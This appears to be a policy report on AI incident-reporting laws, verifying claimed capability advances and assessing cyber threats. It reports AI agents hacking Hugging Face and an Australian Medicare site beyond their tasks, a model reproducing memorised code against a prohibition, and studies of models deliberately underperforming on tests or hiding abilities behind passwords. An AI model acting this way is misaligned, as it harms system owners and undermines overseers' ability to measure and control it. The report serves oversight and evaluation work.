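In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. This rule could have alerted the government to a breakthrough, because any company doing such a large training run also had to report its test results. The rule's legal basis was weak because it relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that, as O'Brien and colleagues note, the government had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

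Federal officials now rely on voluntary arrangements, including the testing under Executive Order 14409. These arrangements sometimes work. In late 2026, for example, AI companies privately told the government about weaknesses in encryption. The remaining duties are in state law.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. CounselStack, a legal database, reproduces the law's reporting section. The law firm O'Melveny gives the maximum penalty for large developers as $1 million per violation.

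Few events qualify as critical safety incidents. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but only outside an evaluation, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to the same article, and a state official told lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

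OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state's attorney general sued the company, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The lawsuit may encourage companies to contain their models better, but it may also convince them that disclosing an incident voluntarily is risky.

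SB 53 does offer one way to learn of a breakthrough before it causes harm. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The water result from March might appear in such a summary, but perhaps not until June, and only if the company's assessment treated it as a catastrophic risk.

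The law's sponsors intended it to produce evidence for later policy. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's logic as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving government the means to check their claims. It concludes that California still has to make sure the state gets enough information about serious incidents. Checking has been difficult so far. In August 2026 the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying. A month later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

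New York and Illinois follow the same model with shorter deadlines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York's law requires disclosure within 72 hours and lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. Illinois's SB 315 also allows 72 hours. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this period starts when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred. That wording should make it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation.

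Illinois also requires an annual outside audit of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither of the other states requires this. An auditor might find incidents that the company overlooked or chose not to report, but this could take up to a year.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that SB 315 closely tracks the definitions in the two earlier laws. Faster reporting doesn't help when an event falls outside the definition, so all three states could miss another attack like the one on Hugging Face. The penalties are also small for these companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

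### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act uses all three triggers to some extent. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the Act's test for "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model meets this test once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The notification gives the Commission a list of powerful models, but it would not reveal that one of them had unexpectedly gained the ability to break into water systems.

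Developers of these models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The reporting duty covers accidents and, as in California, applies to breakthroughs only indirectly. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. How much the Commission learns about the strongest systems could depend on whether that exemption covers a model that a company uses internally for months.

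The EU's most distinctive tool is the "qualified alert", which a scientific panel of independent experts can send to the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level. The Commission can then investigate. No harm has to occur first, so the panel could raise an alert about a breakthrough. The weakness is that the panel needs grounds for suspicion. It can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but it needs grounds for that too, and for an unreleased model these would probably have to come from a leak, an incident or an insider.

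| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Maximum penalty | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Continuing reports | None stated in the order | A breakthrough, if the company's tests revealed it |
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation | Accidents; occasionally a breakthrough, through the internal-risk summaries |
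| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation | Mostly accidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million | Mostly accidents |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Two weeks for a new model; no undue delay for incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Accidents; a breakthrough if the panel has reason to suspect one |

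Legal summaries differ on the maximum penalty for repeat violations in New York. The New York Law Journal (2025) gives a maximum of $3 million, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, which covers the later amendments, mentions a cap of $1 million per violation.

### How long disclosure takes: the Medicare breach

Legal deadlines show only how quickly a company must report once it has discovered something. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian parliament later received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them:

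- **19 June:** An internal agent without the usual safeguards, working on a request to research medical spending, hacks the site and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, having found it in a review of past agent activity.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
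- **11 September:** Agency staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the site is vulnerable.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have now heard of the breach, nine days after the email.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response. The damage appears to have been limited, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

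The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia, and nine within the Australian government. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the email forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by almost four. Neither deadline would have shortened the initial delay of up to 54 days, because both start only when a company discovers the incident. To shorten that delay, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents while they work.

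SB 53 would probably not have helped Australia. The breach killed and injured nobody, so it probably did not qualify for reporting under the law. Even if it had, the report would have gone to an office in California, which may pass reports to state agencies and the US federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. A company that gives its agents access to the whole internet needs a contact in each country where they might cause trouble.

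The delay inside the Australian government was the shortest and should be the easiest to fix. OpenAI's email described a security vulnerability, and staff handled it as one, alongside tips from the public. An electronic signature of the kind O'Brien and colleagues suggest could have brought the email to someone's attention on the first day. A form with a box for "an AI agent did this" could have sent a copy to the AI Safety Institute immediately.

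If a dangerous ability takes ten months to reach open-weight models, a delay like this one uses up about 30% of the time available for preparing defences. Hugging Face learned of the intrusion into its own systems much sooner because its staff detected the attack while it was happening, which few organisations can count on doing.

### Whistleblowers as a second channel

An employee or outside tester can report a breakthrough that a company has decided not to disclose. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found that the United States had no whistleblower protection for employees of AI companies or for the evaluators those companies hired, many of whom had signed confidentiality agreements. General employment law often protects people who report a crime or a breach of regulations, but a model that unexpectedly learns to attack water systems may involve neither.

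SB 53 partly closed this gap. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has clearly broken the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the company has no duty to report such a danger to the state. The law can therefore protect an employee who reports a dangerous breakthrough that the company doesn't have to report.

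The protection leaves out many of the people who might need it. It applies to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. In the water example, a safety tester on the company's staff would probably qualify, but an engineer on another team who saw the result might not, and an outside evaluator who ran the test would have no protection. LawAI also notes that the danger must reach the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, which an insider with one alarming test result may find hard to judge.

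Illinois goes somewhat further. Its law creates confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and Davis Wright Tremaine lists stronger internal reporting duties among the law's distinctive features. The EU's AI Act extends general EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. To be protected, an insider who knows only of a surprising new ability may therefore still have to identify a rule the company broke.

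Extending whistleblower protection to contractors and outside evaluators would be an easy improvement, since they may see dangerous results before any official does and have less reason to shield the company. Their reports could still be hard to use, because an insider may know of only one test and have no copy of the model, and the company may dispute the account. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send, but it and the attorney general have discretion over whether to forward those reports, or an employee's warning, to the federal government.

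## Checking that a reported advance is real

A company's announcement, an insider's warning or a jump in a public score is not enough to establish that an advance happened or how large it is. Someone other than the person who reported it has to check both quickly.

### The order of the checks

Testers can put most reported advances through five checks, starting with access because nothing else is possible without it.

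1. **Get access to the model.** In a demonstration, the developer picks what people see. Testers need to choose their own questions and, if possible, run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see the questions or substitute another model. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the agency downloaded this Chinese open-weight model and began by reproducing two of the developer's own scores. Testers who can't reproduce a published score may have set the model up wrongly.
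2. **Repeat the result on unseen tasks.** The tasks should be new or private.
3. **Vary the elicitation effort.** Elicitation is the work testers put into drawing out the most a model can do, for example with better instructions, more tools or more attempts. If scores are still rising at the highest level of effort, the model can do more than the test has shown.
4. **Ask a second, independent team.** It should use different tasks and have no stake in the first team's answer.
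5. **Find out what the result cost.** The cost includes money, time, failed attempts and human help. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours at a cost of millions of dollars, according to The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. Few organisations could pay for such an effort today, though the price will probably fall.

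In an emergency, several teams can do this work in parallel while the company limits access to the model for a few days.

### Scores that are too high

Scores are probably inflated most often because the model has seen the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, only five points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI (2026) also gave both models PortBench, a programming test that it wrote and keeps private. DeepSeek's model scored 44% on PortBench and Anthropic's scored 60%. Leaked questions would explain why the gap grew from five points to 16, but PortBench may also be better at telling strong models apart.

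A model can draw on memorised material to pass a test even when the questions are new. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has been changed, but it couldn't do this with a bank's private software. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove the memory. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even though Irregular had prohibited it. The 80% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because in some runs the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already reached.

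Hidden human help also makes a model look better than it is. A person may have chosen the promising approach, thrown out the failures or corrected a step halfway through. Awan (2026) makes a related point in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, that OpenAI's agents built on earlier human research into the Navier–Stokes equations. These human contributions limit how much a responder can infer about what the AI would do alone, though they don't make a result less true.

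Researchers can deal with this by describing who did what. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In a passage quoted by the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they named the AI model and its settings, credited it with the main ideas, and explained that people had verified and simplified the work. A checker should ask a company for at least these details, and also for the number of problems on which the system failed, because one success in two attempts is much stronger evidence of ability than one in 200.

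### Scores that are too low

Small changes in set-up can lower a model's score. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, it used instructions from the developer, Z.ai, that told the model how to format its answers. Without these instructions, the model scored 5–10% lower, although its mathematical ability was the same.

The number of attempts matters when judging a reported success. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it once in ten attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since one success is compatible with a true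 rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the model would probably do worse against a real company.

The testers also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Testers can try several limits to find out whether a limit is lowering a model's score. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of tasks with 1 million tokens, 30% with 10 million and 40% with 100 million. The success rate is still rising, so 40% is a minimum. If the last two figures were 30% and 31%, more tokens would be unlikely to help.

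CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured capability on versions of the American models without the public versions' external filters, because safeguards can interrupt a test.

A model may also do worse because it is being tested. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the safety lab Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with a document saying that developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored high. The model got more answers wrong than it otherwise did. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied a possible remedy in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to hide an ability unless the instructions contained a password, then found that further training on a few good examples often restored the ability. Testers can do this only if they can train the model, and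 good examples will be scarce for anything that people can't yet do themselves.

### How much a pass proves

Suppose that 5% of reported breakthroughs are real, and that a check passes 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. The check sounds reliable, but a report that passes it is still more likely to be false than real. Out of 1,000 reports:

| Stage | Real advances | False alarms | Chance that a remaining report is real |
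|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After passing one check | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| After passing a second, independent check | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |

False alarms start out 19 times as common as real advances, so even if only a small share of them pass the first check, they can still outnumber the real advances that pass.

Requiring a reported advance to pass both checks wrongly rejects 19% of real advances. If the reported ability would be dangerous, testers who see a failure should try harder to elicit the ability before they drop the report.

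The starting figure of 5% deserves as much thought as the checks. It may be too high for an anonymous post and is much too low for a company whose last several announcements were correct. If 30% of a source's reports are real, passing one check raises the chance that a report is real to 79%, and passing two raises it to 97%. An office that records who reported what, and how it turned out, can replace these guesses with its own figures.

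### When two checks share a weakness

The rise from 32% to 81% depends on the checks being independent. If both teams use the same leaked questions, every false alarm that passed the first check will also pass the second, and the chance that the advance is real stays at 32%. If half of the 95 surviving false alarms pass the second check, while real advances still pass 90% of the time, the chance rises only to 46%.

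Two teams can share a weakness even if they use different test questions. They may use the same testing software, rely on the same AI model to grade answers, or have the same reason to want a particular result. Before the second team starts work, someone should list what it has in common with the first.

Several teams tested GLM-5.3. Z.ai itself gave the first warning on 14 August 2026, when it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). CAISI published an assessment on 17 September. Anthropic's researchers then found that the model could build complete attacks on its own (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Irregular ran 13 attack scenarios on simulated networks, and the model completed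 three of them at least once, which was Irregular's strongest result for any open-weight model.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and might benefit if people thought a rival's model was dangerous. Z.ai might want its model to seem powerful. But their interests and the tests differ, so the advance was very likely real. Its size is less certain, given how much the model relied on memory in Irregular's other tests.

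Teams can also disagree because they measured different things. In June 2026 the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep both found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI found it well behind, but had tested how well it exploited vulnerabilities and solved hacking puzzles, so both findings could be right.

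### A proof that anyone can check

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which two computer scientists proposed in 1999, concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver must set variables to true or false to satisfy many conditions, each involving up to three of them. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case solving time grows exponentially, so that each extra variable multiplies the work by some fixed factor greater than 1. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation.

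Both companies provided proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Anyone can run the check without having to trust the AI that wrote the proof or the company that owns it. Such a check passes almost no false reports. If it passed one in 1,000 of them, instead of the one in ten used in the earlier arithmetic, a single pass would raise the chance that an advance is real from 5% to 98%.

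Lean is especially useful when a proof is too long to read. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis, an 1859 question about prime numbers, takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than 16 years to finish.

People still have to check that the statement Lean verified means the same as the one announced, as Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out about OpenAI's proof. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean version covered a weaker theorem than the one announced. At Anthropic, AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one, and other instances of the models that wrote the proof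 reviewed it. Copies of a model are likely to share its misunderstandings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reviewers.

Outside researchers largely settled the matter. They posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described an even simpler one. A specialist can read a short proof in full and see exactly what it establishes.

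Anthropic's algorithm was a real advance but no immediate danger. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), it beats trying every possibility only on puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write such a puzzle down.

### A rumour that nobody could check

The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If it can (P = NP), most encryption is breakable in theory. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) reported that by 23 November 2026, three days after the news about the Riemann hypothesis, social media users were panicking that AI was about to settle the question. There was no proof, program or precise statement to examine, so none of the five checks could be applied.

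Responders could still have asked what would follow if the rumour were true. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, and a proof of that would not break any encryption. Aaronson's confidence that P does not equal NP had been 97%. It fell to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and rose to 96% on 24 November, after both companies proved a related conjecture in algebra. By his estimate, there was only a 4% chance of the alarming answer, that P = NP. A former government cryptographer told Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, that even a proof that P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to use.

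A second rumour was harder to dismiss. Basu and Sabin also quote Aaronson as saying that, based on several reliable sources, he was "virtually certain" AI companies were holding back major discoveries in cryptography. Outsiders couldn't check this claim either, and the sources may all have heard it from one person. But a week after Aaronson wrote this, US officials confirmed that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption.

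A rumour that nobody can check may still be true. When it comes from a well-placed person, it justifies asking the companies directly and taking small steps that would be useful anyway. Experts told Basu and Sabin that many organisations don't know which encryption algorithms they use. Making a list is one such step, and it would help with any future weakness.

### Testing models from abroad

If a foreign company publishes its model's weights, testers can examine the model even when the company refuses to answer questions. CAISI has tested several Chinese models this way, and its results have often been less impressive than those the developers reported.

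CAISI's first large evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all the benchmarks and solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

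CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. Based on DeepSeek's own figures, the gap would be about two months. CAISI combined the benchmark results using the same kind of statistics as Epoch AI's index, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek's model 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving. CAISI also found DeepSeek's model cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks.

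The assessment of GLM-5.2 in July shows how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science questions | 91% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 75% | 74% | 87% | 81% |
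| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 42% | 44% | 61% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39% | 32% (estimate) | 48% | 71% |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser's code | 21% | Not tested | 38% | 41% |

The Chinese models are far behind on long practical tasks, though they seem to have caught up if you look only at mathematics and science scores. The gaps are wide even on some practical tasks whose questions are public, so leaked answers can't be the whole explanation.

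CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In 41 tasks, it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The same report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, compared with the 21% that CAISI had published two weeks earlier. The two reports differ by about three points on the same model and test, so small gaps between scores don't mean much.

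Fasano and colleagues report that in its most recent assessment, in September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. Z.ai's warning had been broadly right in this case.

CAISI may itself be biased. When it published the 2025 evaluation, NIST released a statement in which the Secretary of Commerce said it showed that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda, and points out that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap where CAISI shows a widening one. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI partly guarded against bias by committing to its tests before it saw the results. UK AISI, which has less stake in American leadership, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, which is another reason for some confidence. But the two institutes work closely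 together, so their checks are only partly independent.

It is also hard to check a claim quickly. CAISI and UK AISI published their results on Kimi K3 seven days after its release, while the assessment of GLM-5.2 took 22 days and that of GLM-5.3 took 34. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Three days is enough to run one or two automatic tests, but probably not to try different elicitation methods or bring in a second team. A preliminary result at that point would be useful if the agency labelled it preliminary and published a fuller assessment later.

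### Estimating computing capacity

If a foreign developer keeps its model private, analysts can at least estimate whether it had enough computing power to train what it describes. Two rough formulas give the operations that the training needed and the operations that the chips could supply:

needed = 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training text

supplied = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of full speed achieved

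DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, for others to check the training time it reported. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on chips rated at about 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.0 × 10^25 operations in that time, so they must have run at about a third of full speed. That efficiency is ordinary, so the reported hours are believable. A figure above 100% would have meant that DeepSeek was hiding chips or had described the model falsely.

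For a secret project, analysts have to estimate the number of chips from purchases, electricity use or satellite pictures of data centres, and the estimate may be several times too high or too low. Such an estimate can show that a reported training run was impossible, but it can't show how good a model is, because that also depends on the methods used.

### Separating original progress from distillation

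Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It matters to responders because a developer that depends on it needs continuing access to other companies' models. Blocking that access would slow that developer down, but would have little effect on one that makes its own advances.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A White House memorandum of April 2026 states that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they may seem comparable on selected benchmarks. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 fit this description, but they are weak evidence of distillation because they would also fit a model trained hard for public tests.

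There is also evidence against the memorandum's view. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test in which models had to rediscover and exploit real vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM-5.1, which some people allege Z.ai distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Claude. If the allegation is true, Z.ai must have added something of its own, at least for this kind of work.

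The best evidence of distillation is usually in the records of the company whose model was copied, which may include similar questions from thousands of accounts. Close matches in wording or unusual mistakes can also be evidence, although models are often trained on each other's text from the internet. Dates can rule distillation out, since nobody can distil a model before they have access to it. If outsiders get similar gains from a developer's published method without using the outputs of another company's model, the progress is probably original.

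Attackers can use a downloaded model equally well whether its developer invented the methods or copied the answers, so the immediate danger is the same. The distinction does matter for predicting the developer's next model and for choosing a policy to slow the developer down.

### The reaction to DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and stock markets reportedly lost $1 trillion in value (Cloud Security Alliance, *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content*, 2025). Many people had concluded that a Chinese company had matched leading American companies for less than $6 million, and that the world would need far fewer AI chips.

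DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was real, but people misread it. In its technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1, DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure left out earlier research and experiments, as the report stated, and also R1's own additional training. Commentators nevertheless compared it with American companies' spending on whole data centres, which serve many models and millions of users. They could have avoided this mistake by spending an afternoon checking what the figure covered.

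The report had been public for about four weeks before the markets fell, so investors were reacting to attention more than to new evidence. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, four months after OpenAI had released a preview of o1, and was not ahead of the leading American models. Demand for chips did not collapse, and the share price of Nvidia, the main supplier, had more than recovered by that summer.

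R1 mattered for a reason that the panic over chips obscured. Anyone could download a capable reasoning model and read DeepSeek's account of how it was trained. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September, it found them weaker than their American rivals, yet their downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

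## Working out what an advance means for security

Testers can confirm what a model can do without learning whom it endangers. Suppose they have established that a new model can take over a simulated company network. To judge whether this threatens hospitals, an official still has to find out who would use the model against a hospital, which part of the attack it would make easier, and what might still stop the attack.

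### From a capability to a threat

An analyst can get from the test result to the threat in five steps.

1. **Name the attacker.** An intelligence service already employs people who can break into a hospital, so it would gain mainly speed. A criminal with little training might gain an ability they never had.
2. **List the steps of the attack.** A gang that holds hospitals to ransom has to get into the network, take control of it, and then negotiate and collect the money.
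3. **Find the limiting step.** This is the step that most restricts the attacker now, through lack of skill, time or materials.
4. **Measure the uplift on that step.** Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other tools available to them, which include search engines and older models.
5. **Ask what defences remain.** A hospital may have staff who watch for intruders, and spare copies of its files that let it refuse to pay.

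Suppose the gang spends 100 hours of skilled work on each hospital: 10 getting in, 60 taking control and 30 negotiating and collecting. If a model cuts the 60 hours to 5, the total falls to 45, and the gang can attack 2.2 times as many hospitals in the same time. That uplift is much smaller than the twelvefold speedup in taking control. Negotiating and collecting now take two-thirds of the gang's time, which limits how much even a perfect hacking model could add. Having police trace ransom payments might now do more good than restricting the model further.

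The result also depends on defences. Suppose hospitals used to face 100 attacks and stop 80, so 20 succeeded. If attacks rise to 222 and defences stay the same, about 44 will succeed. Hospitals would have to stop 91% of attacks to get back to 20. An analyst will seldom have figures this exact, but rough ones are enough to show which step most needs testing.

### What the tests of Mythos Preview showed

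Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two ways the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model. One used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

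Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attack strings dozens of steps together, so AISI also built a simulated company network of about 20 computers, called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so the results probably understate what it could do with more tokens.

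The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which is used to simulate an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the network, so this failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. The simulated networks had no security staff or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. For the hospital, then, the test covers the step that takes the gang 60 hours, but not getting in. It also does not show whether a watchful security team would have caught the model.

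A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. An assessment should therefore record which version was tested, and testers should repeat the tests when the developer changes the model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looks at two earlier steps of an attack, finding a software flaw and building an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). On Epoch's cyber index, which is based mostly on tests of exploit-building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. Some sceptics had thought it no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they were looking at results from an early version.

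The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview to check their software, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked. Crediting the whole increase to the new model would overestimate its uplift.

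By December, stronger models had passed a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls, whose designers had not deliberately planted any way to break in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models took over the network in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Thesis9 also notes that a set-up error had given the model a head start, and that again no security team was watching.

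The April results justified a warning to organisations with small, neglected networks, and the December results justify a wider one because stronger controls alone did not stop the best models. The most useful next test would put skilled defenders on the network, which AISI plans to do. The same abilities can help a hospital's software suppliers find flaws before attackers do, and Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry report, tells companies to weigh such benefits too.

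### A trial with people on biological risk

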